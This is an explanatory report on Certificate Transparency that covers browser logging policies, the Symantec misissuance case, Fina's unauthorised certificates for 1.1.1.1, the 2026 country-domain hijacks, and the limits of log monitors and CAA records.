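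Apple has required the same numbers of SCTs for certificates issued since 21 April 2021 (Wilson, 2021, *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*). It counts at most one SCT per log operator for shorter-lived certificates and at most two for longer-lived ones, so both kinds also need SCTs from at least two operators. Firefox requires "essentially, 2 SCTs", according to Keeler.

Chrome used to require that one of the log operators be Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) removed that requirement for certificates issued on or after 15 April 2022.

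### The broken certificates of December 2025

Each log now accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months long, so CAs have to move to new logs twice a year. In late 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days, so CAs began to need logs for the first half of 2027 on 29 November 2025.

Google's new logs reached Chrome's list 40 days late because someone had set a 70-day timer for a 30-day trial, and copies of Chrome that had missed recent updates might not recognise them. DigiCert's new logs were missing from Apple's list. Some CAs used these logs even though plenty of others were available.

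Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, searched its copy of the logs and found 16 CAs whose new certificates some or all of the main browsers would reject. A week after the first public warning, only five had fixed their systems, according to his agwa.name blog post *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). Cybertrust Japan and NAVER also mishandled a field of the SCT that static logs fill with data and older logs leave empty. Cybertrust Japan left the field blank and NAVER copied it in the wrong encoding, and either error invalidates the log's signature.

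Ayer thought the CAs' task was very easy, since they only had to download Apple's and Google's lists and choose logs marked "usable" on both. Rob Stradling, replying to Ayer (2025) in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, disagreed, saying that one company's list did not distinguish usable logs from those not yet usable, and that another company sometimes took months longer than expected to approve a log.

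The count covers CAs and gives no total for the sites affected, but some customers did notice the failures. The Chinese CA SHECA reissued certificates after a complaint, and a CA's incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla describes customers who saw Chrome's error page. Site owners who had paid for a certificate and installed it correctly found that some visitors could not reach their sites, though the failures did not expose anyone to a false certificate. Routine maintenance of the logs could still cause such failures seven years after Chrome's general rule.

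### What changed in June 2026

The CA/Browser Forum, a body of CAs and browser makers, sets common rules called the Baseline Requirements. A CA that breaks them must publish an incident report and explain how it will prevent a repeat. Ayer complained that most of the December errors would never get such a report, because neither the Baseline Requirements nor any root program's policy required a certificate to carry SCTs. Stradling argued that the wrongly encoded SCTs were still violations, because the Baseline Requirements require any SCTs present to be in the correct format.

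Until 2026, a CA could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking a rule, and some did so for customers who did not need it to work in browsers. Chrome, Safari and later Firefox rejected such certificates.

Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA in Chrome's trust store to record each precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the certificate itself. The requirement took effect on 15 June 2026. Until then, the policy had only recommended logging, within 24 hours. A CA that fails to comply must now report the failure publicly and may lose its place in Chrome's trust store. Let's Encrypt reported itself on Mozilla's bug tracker even for a trivial lapse, because its own policy document still lacked a statement that version 1.8 required by 15 June.

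DigiCert (2026) told customers that the rule covers both precertificates and final certificates, but the policy still only recommends logging final certificates. Read literally, it also does not require a CA to create a precertificate, so a certificate issued without one might go unlogged. On 1 June, DigiCert closed this gap for its own customers by removing the option to keep certificates out of the logs.

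The new duty is separate from the browser's check and less strict, requiring one log instead of SCTs from two operators. Under Chrome's policy, issuing a certificate with too few SCTs is still not a violation. Most of the December errors would have complied with the June rule because Chrome recognised the logs involved. The rule also would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who was not following policies. The browser's refusal to accept certificates with too few SCTs is still what protects against an attacker. The duty adds a public record of certificates that honest CAs issue for uses outside the browser.

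Some certificates are not subject to the logging requirement. Chrome's policy exempts private CAs, which companies set up for their own machines, and does not apply to public CAs that only other trust stores include. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy update that added requirements for documentation and audits but none for logging. An unlogged certificate also still works in any program that does not check for SCTs.

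### Who decides which logs count

Browser makers, above all Google, can therefore impose rules that the CA industry never agreed to. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* says the Chrome team includes logs at its "sole discretion" and may remove them "at any time, and for any reason". Firefox and Microsoft's Edge use Google's list and Apple keeps its own, so in practice Google and Apple decide which logs matter.

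MerkleMap objects that Google used Chrome's market position to promote static logs instead of taking the design through a standards body. MerkleMap has a rival log program, but its point about procedure is sound. However, RFC 9162 went through the IETF and went unused, while several operators adopted static logs within nine months of Chrome's decision to accept them.

Google consults others about its rules, but they don't get a vote. It postponed the 2017 deadline after hearing objections, and it revised its root policy in January 2024 in response to comments from CAs. DeBlasio asked for opinions before Chrome dropped its requirement for an SCT from an older log. Google's power is limited more by the fact that most site owners want their certificates to work on iPhones too, so a log that only Google accepts is of little use to them.

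The better defence of letting browsers require logging is that CAs had well over a year to log EV certificates voluntarily and mostly did not. An industry agreement would have needed the consent of the companies whose errors the logs would expose.

### Host names in public view

Langley had worried in 2012 that logging would expose internal machine names, and this became a real objection once logging was compulsory. Outsiders who see a certificate for payroll-test.example.com learn that the machine exists and roughly what it does. Companies have also wanted to hide the names of unannounced products. CAs proposed redaction, in which the log would show only part of the name.

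Chrome refused to support hiding names in log entries. According to its documentation, attackers and untrustworthy CAs could use hidden names to conceal certificates that endanger users, and no proposal had balanced this risk against the needs of site owners. A redacted entry would also be of little use to a monitor, because Google's staff, for example, could not tell whether a certificate for "something under google.com" was theirs without seeing the full name.

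Redaction caused another problem at Symantec, which let customers remove full domain names from what it sent to the logs. The option was meant for internal domains, but several large public websites selected it by accident, and in 2016 Chrome rejected their SCTs as invalid. In a sample from July 2018, eight of the ten sites that caused the most CT errors still did so because of this option.

Stark and colleagues add that internal names also leak in other ways, for instance when a computer looks them up in the domain name system. Those leaks are scattered, whereas anyone can search the logs for every name under a company's domain in a few seconds.

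Owners can keep machine names out of public logs in a few ways. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com reveals none of the machine names it covers, but a thief who steals its key can impersonate any of those machines. Companies can also run a private CA, which puts nothing in public logs but works only on devices that have its root certificate installed, so it suits staff laptops better than the computers of customers or suppliers.

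For years, administrators had a third option, which was to buy certificates for the company's internal domains from a public CA and set the company's browsers to accept them unlogged. Apple offers such a setting for managed devices, and Chrome and Firefox have equivalents. The setting has been much less useful since June 2026, because a CA that follows Chrome's policy normally logs the precertificate, which contains the full domain name, before the customer receives the certificate.

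## Symantec, 2015 to 2018: misissued certificates found in the logs

Google found an EV certificate for its own domain that it had never ordered in the logs less than nine months after Chrome began requiring EV certificates to be logged. The certificate came from Symantec, an American security company that had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also owned the Thawte and GeoTrust brands. Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, according to Google. In 2018, browsers were withdrawing trust from all of Symantec's roots.

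### A precertificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte CA signed an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had found it in logs run by Google and DigiCert. The precertificate was valid for one day and came from an internal test at Symantec. Google blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome and said it had no reason to believe users were at risk.

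Symantec later said it learned of the problem on 16 September, two days after the signing. DigiNotar's false certificate for Google had gone undetected for far longer.

Symantec said its test certificates had never left its labs and had not affected anyone's security, according to SC Magazine's *Symantec terminates employees for unauthorized HTTPS certificates*. Symantec dismissed three employees.

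### From 23 certificates to more than 2,700

Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report*, published on 2 October 2015, describes an "exhaustive review" of over 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. The review found 23 that Symantec had issued for other organisations' domains without permission: six for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera and ten for three unnamed organisations. Symantec said the testing tool had destroyed all the private keys, so the certificates had never endangered anyone. It also said it had "first discovered and immediately disclosed" the problem, but in answers to Mozilla in April 2017 it described the same discovery as "externally reported".

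Google's engineers searched the logs themselves and found several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Google passed them to the other root programs on 6 October, and Symantec reopened its investigation two days later. On 12 October, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for domains belonging to 76 owners, and 3,073 for domains that nobody had registered. It cut the second figure to 2,548 the next day.

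The certificates for unregistered domains were less serious. The Baseline Requirements had allowed them until April 2014, and Symantec had failed to update its test procedure when the rule changed. Mozilla did not think them dangerous enough to block. But the other 164 were the same kind of certificate as the original 23, so the exhaustive review had missed about seven in eight of them.

Outsiders then checked Symantec's new list in a public discussion that Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson had opened (Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*). Rob Stradling, who worked for the rival CA Comodo, counted 184 distinct certificates, although Symantec had announced 164. The list had 187 rows, including three duplicates, so it probably included the first 23 certificates as well as the 164. Stradling also looked up every serial number in the logs and in Comodo's records of websites it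 had scanned. Two of the certificates had been in use on public websites in 2011 and 2013, although Symantec had said that its test certificates never left the lab. Symantec replied that these two were properly issued. Gervase Markham of Mozilla had already suggested that an error in the list was more likely than a threat to users.

This kind of checking worked poorly for non-EV certificates, because Symantec had not been required to log them. When Mozilla was deciding which test certificates Firefox should block, its engineers could not find the non-EV ones in any log. Symantec had no plans to add them, and some of the domain owners had asked it not to disclose details. Wilson wrote in *Add Symantec Test Certs to OneCRL* that Mozilla could assess the EV certificates but did not have enough information about the rest. Google had found a handful of certificates in the logs that Symantec had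 missed in its first count. Symantec found thousands more in its own records after Google confronted it.

### Google's demand that Symantec log everything

On 28 October 2015, Google announced that Symantec would have to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, or Chrome might show warnings on its customers' sites. Sleevi called it "obviously concerning" that a CA could not work out the extent of its own problem even after an audit. Google also wanted Symantec to explain why it had missed the additional certificates, and to have an outside auditor test the claim that employees never had access to the private keys. Mozilla adopted most of the same demands.

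Symantec had already conceded in its first report that the incident showed that logs, combined with monitoring by domain owners, could be effective at detecting misissued certificates.

Symantec hired the accounting firm Deloitte to search the 2.18 million certificates that were active on 3 November 2015. Deloitte scored them for risk, reviewed the paperwork for the riskiest and sampled the rest. A few new test certificates appeared in the meantime, because Symantec had set its new domain name check to run after signing instead of before. Wilson nevertheless recorded the work as complete in 2016 in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs*. A commenter there had asked whether there was a set number of times a CA could fail, but Mozilla had no such limit.

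### CrossCert and the other partners

On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer of SSLMate published about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. He had found them by searching the logs for the words "test" and "example". Some were for example.com, whose owner told Ayer that it had not authorised them, according to SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates*. Symantec's systems had issued 127 of the 270.

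All 127 came through CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners, known as registration authorities, that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates from its systems. The others were Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. CrossCert issued 21 of the certificates between 2010 and 2012 and the other 106 from July 2016 on, so Deloitte's search of certificates active in November 2015 could not have found any of them.

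Symantec's software had flagged all but three of the 106 recent orders because they contained the word "test", but CrossCert's managers overrode the flags. Symantec (2017) explained a week after Ayer's post that most of these certificates belonged to a new service that let customers try out a certificate before buying more. Symantec shut CrossCert out of its systems on the day of the post, and the next morning it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

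The root programs then asked how this had happened, and Symantec's answers did it more damage than the certificates. Symantec said that nobody there had reviewed the records of overridden flags. After the 2015 incident it had retrained its own staff but not its partners, reasoning that the partners had no access to the test tool involved.

Symantec had relied on outside audits to check whether its partners followed the rules. *Issue T*, Symantec's longer account of the affair, says the company had since learned that CrossCert's audit left out some of the CAs it issued from, to save money. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. At Certsuperior, auditors found poorly trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which lists the confirmed problems along with Symantec's replies, concludes that the claim of oversight "rings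 fairly hollow". Mozilla considered it luck that the other partners had not repeated CrossCert's mistakes.

Nobody could have learned about the audits or the ignored flags from the logs. The partners' certificates had no mark distinguishing them from Symantec's own. Ayer found 127 certificates in the logs with signatures that Symantec could not disown, and the root programs used them to get answers about everything else.

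### 127 or 30,000

On 23 March 2017, Google's Chrome team proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec's existing certificates in stages. It wrote that the initial set of 127 had "expanded to include at least 30,000 certificates". Symantec (2017) replied the next day, calling Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading". It insisted that the number was 127 and that consumers had not been harmed.

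The two companies were counting different things. In April, Symantec gave Mozilla the number of active certificates that each partner had approved:

| Partner | Active certificates |
|---|---|
| Certisign | 13,521 |
| CrossCert | 10,603 |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 |
| Certisur | 2,935 |
| Total | 31,489 |

Google's figure of 30,000 evidently covered all the certificates that depended on the four partners' checks, while Symantec's figure of 127 covered those that Ayer had found and Symantec had traced to CrossCert.

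Symantec's own figures soon showed that 127 was too low. By April it had reviewed 4,316 of Certsuperior's certificates and found errors in 228, or about 5%, including misspelt company names, imprecise place names and missing documents. Symantec revoked the certificates within 24 hours. Google's figure of 30,000 was also misleading, because its post described a growing "scope of misissuance". A reader would take that to mean 30,000 certificates with known faults, but the reviews had found far fewer. Google could fairly say that neither company knew how many of the 30,000 were sound.

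### Harm and proportion

Nobody has reported an attack that used any of these certificates, and neither Google nor Mozilla claimed there had been one. CrossCert told Symantec that it had checked its customers' identities properly, but Symantec was still verifying this in early 2017.

The logs could not show whether an attack had been possible, because a log entry contains the public key but does not show who holds the private key. Symantec maintained that its tool had destroyed the private keys of the 2015 test certificates, while Mozilla wrote that Symantec's staff would have had access to them. Wilson's summary of the completed audit work describes the search for more misissued certificates but gives no finding about the keys.

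Symantec argued that revoking certificates disrupts the people who rely on them, so a CA should revoke them only when there is a clear security risk. It preferred to recheck everything its partners had approved and to end the partner programme for web certificates. Mozilla called the shutdown "swift and comprehensive", but pointed out that the Baseline Requirements require a CA to revoke a certificate once it learns that the certificate was issued against the rules. For partners other than CrossCert, the rechecking also relied on the partners' records, which were in doubt.

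Google argued that Symantec posed a risk because it had given at least four other companies the means to issue certificates for any domain, supervised them badly and disclosed problems only when asked about them specifically. This was also Symantec's second such failure in a year and a half.

Some site owners objected in the public discussion of Google's proposal. One accused Google of punishing "30,000+ innocent bystanders" to hurt Symantec, and thought it highly unlikely that even one Symantec certificate would ever cause harm. Another replied that trust in a CA is all or nothing. A third asked for figures on CAs other than Symantec. That was a fair request, since more than half of Ayer's suspicious certificates came from those CAs. Jeremy (2017), in *Test Certificates*, told the CA/Browser Forum that a wider search of certificates labelled as tests had found 663 across many CAs.

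Mozilla took longer to decide. It reviewed each allegation and dropped two after hearing Symantec's side. In April, Markham (2017) wrote that it was reasonable to let Symantec propose its own remedies first. When Google revised its plan in May, Markham asked Mozilla's community to suggest changes and explain why each would be "necessary and proportionate".

Symantec was right that Google had overstated the count and that there were no known victims. The case for removal was still stronger, because a CA's signature gives little assurance if the CA does not know how its partners are using it. Certificates found in the logs led to compulsory logging and audits in 2015 and to removal in 2017, though removal was a judgement by the root programs and did not follow automatically from the logs.

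### Removing trust in stages

Browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. Google did not think it could treat Symantec the same way, because Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data. Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption, since busy sites dominate it. Many older devices recognised only long-established roots, several of which Symantec owned. Google and Apple also ran intermediate CAs under Symantec's GeoTrust root.

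Google's proposal gives further reasons for withdrawing trust gradually. If browsers suddenly distrust a CA, site owners have no time to choose a good replacement, and until they do, their visitors see so many warnings that they learn to ignore them. If only one browser withdraws trust, users tend to blame the browser.

Under the March plan, Chrome would have gradually lowered the maximum age of the Symantec certificates it accepted from 33 months to nine. New certificates would have lasted at most nine months, so that every site could move within that time if Google had to act again. Chrome would also have stopped showing company names for Symantec's EV certificates for at least a year. One participant suggested starting with milder warnings and making them more severe with each release. Sleevi answered that browsers would meanwhile keep sending cookies and other private data over connections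 secured by those certificates.

The browser makers eventually agreed on a different plan. From 1 December 2017, an independent CA would run the systems that issued Symantec's certificates, and browsers would stop trusting the old certificates in two steps. Google (2017) announced that Chrome 66, due to reach beta users in March 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016. Symantec had been required to log every certificate it issued from that date, so the first step covered those it had not been required to log. Mozilla scheduled the same step for Firefox in May 2018 and the removal of Symantec's roots, with some exceptions, for October. Mozilla could have moved earlier, but Markham noted that Firefox would then have been the first browser to risk breaking sites.

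Symantec picked DigiCert as the independent CA, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business instead of building new systems that browsers would trust. DigiCert (2017) told customers in November that it was replacing Symantec's infrastructure and its procedures for checking applicants, and that it would begin replacing the affected certificates for free as early as 1 December. Customers would keep ordering through Symantec's existing website.

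## Who reads the logs: the 1.1.1.1 certificates and the hijacked country domains

Google found Symantec's precertificate for google.com within four days by reading the logs. In two later incidents, well-equipped companies responded more slowly. Cloudflare overlooked twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of its best-known addresses, for a year and a half, until strangers pointed them out. In September 2026, attackers obtained certificates for Google's own domains in three countries, and most of them stayed valid for more than four days.

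### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, a server at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into network addresses. About 60% of the queries it receives travel unencrypted, so anyone along the way can read or change them. Devices that encrypt their queries use a certificate to verify that they have reached the real resolver. A device can't look up its resolver's name before it has a resolver, so it connects directly to 1.1.1.1, and the certificate has to contain that address.

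The Croatian CA Fina signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without asking Cloudflare. Most of what is known about them comes from Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said it had entered the IP addresses incorrectly while testing its issuing system, and that the certificates had ended up in the public logs as a result. It gave a similar explanation to the Australian news site iTnews, whose article *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* adds that engineers are notorious for using 1.1.1.1 as a dummy address in experiments.

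Cloudflare objected that publishing a test certificate is not an error. Fina's mistake was using its production keys to sign a certificate for an address without the owner's consent.

The dates also make a single mistake unlikely. On 4 October 2024, Fina revoked a certificate 78 seconds after issuing it, then issued another for the same address nine minutes later. On 18 July 2025, it revoked one certificate at 07:01, issued a second at 07:05, revoked that one at 07:09 and issued a third at 07:13. Someone at Fina evidently noticed a problem with these certificates, but the company kept issuing them.

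The 1.1.1.1 certificates would have been easy to spot. They also contained 15 other names, 14 of which included the word "test", and most of those domains did not exist. At least one certificate named a fictional company, TEST D.D. The search for "test" that Ayer used to find Symantec's certificates in 2017 would have found these too.

### Who was exposed

An attacker would have needed the private key to one of the certificates, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic to 1.1.1.1.

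Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare had no way to verify this, just as nobody outside Symantec could verify the same claim about its test keys.

Microsoft's trust store and an EU trust service provider included Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. The exposure was therefore mostly limited to programs that rely on the Windows trust store, including Microsoft's Edge browser.

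Cloudflare searched past internet routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 to intercept it. That search could only detect an attacker who announced a false route to other networks. An attacker already between a user and Cloudflare, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, would leave no trace that Cloudflare could see. Cloudflare said it could not be certain that no attack had taken place.

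A successful attacker could have seen which sites the victim looked up and returned false addresses for them. To impersonate an HTTPS site, the attacker would still have needed a certificate for that site.

### 99 days of waiting

Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days. At least one unrevoked certificate for 1.1.1.1 existed on about 144 of the 564 days between the first issue and the last revocation.

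The first public notice was a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first certificate. Three certificates were still valid, the oldest of them dated 24 May. Its 102 days divide up as follows:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Issue to the first public post | 99 days 6 hours |
| First post to Cloudflare's team taking up the matter | 2 days 6 hours |
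| Cloudflare's team to revocation | 19 hours |

In the second stage, two people reported the certificates through Cloudflare's programme for security reports, but staff misjudged both reports. The team finally acted on a message to a public mailing list about CT. *Incident Report* (2025) opens a thread on Mozilla's policy list in which Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare confirmed the same day that Fina had not had permission.

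Cloudflare contacted Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 on 3 September. By 21:27, Microsoft was blocking the certificates in Windows, and Fina revoked them early the next morning. About 97% of the time that the May certificate was usable had passed before anyone raised an alarm, although its log entry was public. Faster revocation or a shorter merge delay would have made almost no difference.

### Why Cloudflare's alerts missed them

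Cloudflare operates CT logs and a monitor that warns customers about new certificates for their domains. It says it failed in three ways to monitor its own names. The alerting system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare lacked enough filtering to pick out suspicious certificates from the enormous number it orders legitimately, and staff could not review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare also had not switched them on for all its domains.

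The first failure is a programming gap that is easy to fix. The other two are harder, since they would affect any large company that received an e-mail for every new certificate. Reporting only certificates from CAs the company does not use would remove most of the irrelevant alerts. The genuine certificate for 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare reproduces came from DigiCert, so this filter would have flagged Fina's certificates immediately.

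Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most DNS software, unlike browsers, does not require SCTs, so Fina's certificates would have worked in that software without being logged. Cloudflare advised trust stores that include Fina to require logging from all their CAs. Chrome's rule of June 2026 does not cover Fina, because it applies to CAs in Chrome's trust store, which never included Fina.

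### Three hijacked country domains

Each country has a top-level domain, such as .gh for Ghana, run by an organisation called a registry. The registry records which servers answer DNS queries for each name under that domain. In September 2026, attackers broke into the domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as), and changed the records for names belonging to Google and others.

Control of those records let the attackers pass an honest CA's checks. A CA may test whether an applicant controls a domain by supplying a random value and asking the applicant to place it in the domain's DNS records, as Google explains in a post on validation. When the CA looked up google.com.gh, the altered directory sent it to the attackers' server, which returned the right value, so the CA signed the certificate.

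Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), published on 6 October, says that nobody had broken into Google's systems and that the company had "no reason to believe" the CAs had done anything wrong. The CAs' conduct is the main difference from the DigiNotar, Symantec and Fina cases. DigiNotar had lost control of its signing servers, and Fina had signed without checking. Here the CAs followed the procedure correctly, but the false information came from a source they are supposed to rely on.

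These certificates may or may not count as misissued, depending on the definition. Google had not given permission, but the rules require a CA to verify that the applicant controls the domain, and the attackers did. Participants in Mozilla's *Bug 1572287* had settled the same question in 2019, after someone obtained a certificate for google.tg, under Togo's domain. They changed "misissued" in the bug's title to "attacker-controlled".

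Togo's registry had already suffered a similar attack in late 2017, when intruders controlled it for about a week. Chrome did not yet require SCTs for ordinary certificates, so the logs might not have contained all the attackers' certificates. Mozilla drafted a request for every CA to search its records for .tg certificates from those days and check that the holders owned the domains. By 2026, anyone investigating such an attack could start from the logs instead. Google's *Certificate Blocklist* contains certificates from both Togo incidents and one for google.lk in Sri Lanka.

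### From issue to revocation

Google did not name the domains, but reporters found them in the logs within a day. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates for Google* (2026) lists 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains, 11 issued by Let's Encrypt and one by ZeroSSL. The German newsletter Domain Brief read the logs separately and gives the same domains and dates in *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*.

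| Certificates | First logged | Revoked | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for google.com.gh and youtube.com.gh | 22 September, 11:03 to 11:59 | 26 September, 02:41 | 3 days 16 hours |
| One from ZeroSSL for google.com.sl | 25 September, 04:51 | 26 September, 14:56 | 1 day 10 hours |
| Five from Let's Encrypt for google.sl, google.com.sl and youtube.sl | 25 September, 04:36 to 06:07 | 1 October, 19:36 | 6 days 15 hours |
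| Four for google.as and youtube.as | 27 September, 03:33 to 04:37 | 1 October, 19:18 | 4 days 16 hours |

The median interval is about four and a half days. Logging took up almost none of it, because CAs log a precertificate first.

It is less clear when Google noticed. On Tuesday 6 October, it wrote that it had become aware of the hijacks "last week", which suggests 28 September or later. By then, the certificates for Sierra Leone had been in the logs for nearly three days. The Baseline Requirements give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that its check of the domain was unreliable. If Let's Encrypt kept to that limit, it received the evidence about the last nine certificates no earlier than the evening of 30 September.

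Yet three of the certificates had already been revoked on 26 September. It is unclear who requested this, but whoever did could have found the others by searching for similar names. For example, Let's Encrypt and ZeroSSL both issued certificates for google.com.sl that first appeared in the logs in the same minute. ZeroSSL's lasted a day and a half before being revoked, and Let's Encrypt's lasted five days longer. The attackers hijacked American Samoa's domain the day after the early revocations.

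For a company with Google's resources, this is slow. The Symantec case suggests that an intruder who repeated the DigiNotar attack today would probably find google.com more closely watched than google.sl. The Hacker News checked records going back to at least 10 September for the country domains google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as, and found that Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, had issued all the other certificates. A simple alert for any other issuer would therefore have gone off at about noon on 22 September.

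### What an attacker could do in those days

The attackers need only one break-in. While the registry's records are false, the same records that fooled the CA also send visitors to the attackers' server. The server can show a valid certificate, so visitors see a normal padlock. The attackers can read whatever visitors type and collect the login cookies their browsers send.

The certificate still works after the registry restores its records, but its holder needs another way to divert traffic. *Gefälschte Google-Zertifikate* (Sakis, 2026), a post on a German technology blog, mentions a manipulated Wi-Fi network, a hijacked router and a DNS server under the attacker's control. Sakis considered the risk small for a home user in Germany and larger for people in Ghana or Sierra Leone.

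The certificates were also less powerful than DigiNotar's certificate for *.google.com. A browser sends cookies only to the domain they belong to, so a fake google.com.gh site could not have collected cookies set for google.com, but it could have used a convincing login page to collect passwords.

Chrome's users had some protection before the CAs acted, because Google blocked the certificates it knew of using CRLSets, lists of blocked certificates that Chrome downloads without a full update. Other browsers and apps had to rely on the CAs' revocations and their own blocking systems. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's warning that nobody should depend on Chrome's blocking, since it does not reliably protect people who use other software.

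### The count of 32 and the other victims

After dealing with its own domains, Google searched the logs for other certificates from the same attacks and found that the attackers had also obtained certificates for several leading global brands and widely used online services. Google blocked those certificates in Chrome and contacted the owners where it could. It did not name the owners or give a total.

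The figure of 32 certificates comes from iTnews' news report *Attackers hijack ccTLDs to fake certs for Google*. According to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, iTnews compared the public logs with Chrome's blocklist and counted the certificates that matched. For each country, most of the certificates date from a period of about 90 minutes. The 32 include one that Cloudflare's CA issued for another large technology company. CircleID notes that nobody else has reproduced the count.

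The method can find only certificates that Google had already identified and blocked. Google said it might have missed some affected domains, so the true number could be higher. If the 32 include the 12 for Google and YouTube, the remaining 20 were for other organisations, some of which may have learned of the attack only when Google told them.

The clearest benefit of logging in the 2026 case was that once Google knew the three domain endings and the dates, it could search the logs for other companies' certificates from the same hours without asking the registries or the CAs for help. DigiNotar's investigators never established how many false certificates existed, even with access to its servers. Google has not said that the logs alerted it to the hijacks.

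### How complete a monitor's answer is

Both Cloudflare and the reporters who investigated the hijacks used public search services to see what was in the logs, and most domain owners have little choice but to do the same. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that reading even the smallest sufficient set of logs directly would mean processing about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. The volume has grown since, and Let's Encrypt alone now issues more than 5 million certificates on an average day.

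The same study tested whether the services return every certificate they should. The researchers selected 6,000 websites from a list of the million most popular and examined the data in 88 public logs. They compared what five monitoring services returned for those sites, a total of about 3 million certificates. None could guarantee complete results. For some domains, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete.

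This creates a gap that browsers cannot close. A false certificate may have valid SCTs and appear in several correctly run logs, so every browser accepts it, while the owner's monitor reports no problem. The owner cannot tell whether the monitor missed a certificate or there was none to find.

In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Li and colleagues proposed "watchers", programs that send the same queries to several monitors and investigate any differences. In a 52-day trial, their prototype compared six monitors on about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates, and found 14 likely flaws in the monitors' design or programming. Such comparisons take few resources and need no changes to the logs, but they cannot detect a certificate that every monitor has missed.

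None of this research measures how often an omission has concealed a real attack. Both studies also used popular websites, which tend to have many certificates, so a search service has more chances to leave one out. The owner of a small site with two certificates a year may well get more complete results than the studies suggest.

### Monitors that prove their answers

The standard proofs can show that a log contains a particular certificate, but not that it contains no others for the same domain. The log stores entries in order of arrival, so a certificate for google.com could be anywhere among billions of others, and the only way to rule one out is to read every entry.

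Dahlberg and Pulls (2018) proposed a remedy in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*. Each time a log publishes a new tree head, it also sorts the newly added certificates by domain name into a second Merkle tree and includes that tree's top hash in what it signs. It sorts the names with their parts reversed, so that all the names under one domain are next to each other. A tiny version might look like this:

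```
position 0   com.example.shop
position 1   com.google
position 2   com.google.mail
position 3   com.gopro
position 4   gh.com.google
```

Suppose Google asks a monitor for every new certificate under google.com. The monitor returns the entries at positions 1 and 2, their neighbours at 0 and 3, and inclusion proofs for all four. Entry 0 comes alphabetically before google.com, and entry 3 comes after everything under it. The positions are consecutive, so no other certificate can fall between them. If the monitor left out mail.google.com at position 2, Google would see the gap between 1 and 3. If a domain has no new certificates, the two neighbouring entries on either side of where they would appear are enough to prove it.

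The owner no longer has to trust the monitor, but somebody still has to check that the log sorted its entries correctly and left none out of the second tree. Anyone who reads the whole log can do this by rebuilding the tree. One honest reader can therefore check the log for all domain owners, whereas today each owner depends on the monitor it has chosen.

The drawback is that log operators would have to build and sign the extra tree, and neither design in use includes one. Engineers working on "verifiable indices" have a similar aim.

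Proofs of this kind would have helped Cloudflare very little, because its system did not look for IP addresses and an index of domain names would have left them out too. The proofs also do not help an owner who receives too many genuine alerts. They would be more useful to an owner who reads a monitor's reports carefully and needs to know that an empty report is correct.

### What CAA records can prevent

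Domain owners can also try to reduce the number of CAs able to issue for them. A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record is a DNS entry that names the permitted CAs:

```
example.com.   CAA   0 issue "letsencrypt.org"
```

Every CA must check for such a record before signing a certificate, and must refuse if the record lists only other CAs. Any CA may issue a certificate if there is no record. A record can also specify a customer account, so that Let's Encrypt, for example, would reject a request for example.com from any other account.

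CAA therefore deals with the weakest-CA problem as long as the weak CA is honest and competent enough to check the record. An attacker who takes over a company's web server but not its DNS could pass a check that looks for a file on the server. But a CA that the record does not name would still refuse to issue a certificate, and so would a permitted CA if the record limited issuance to the company's account.

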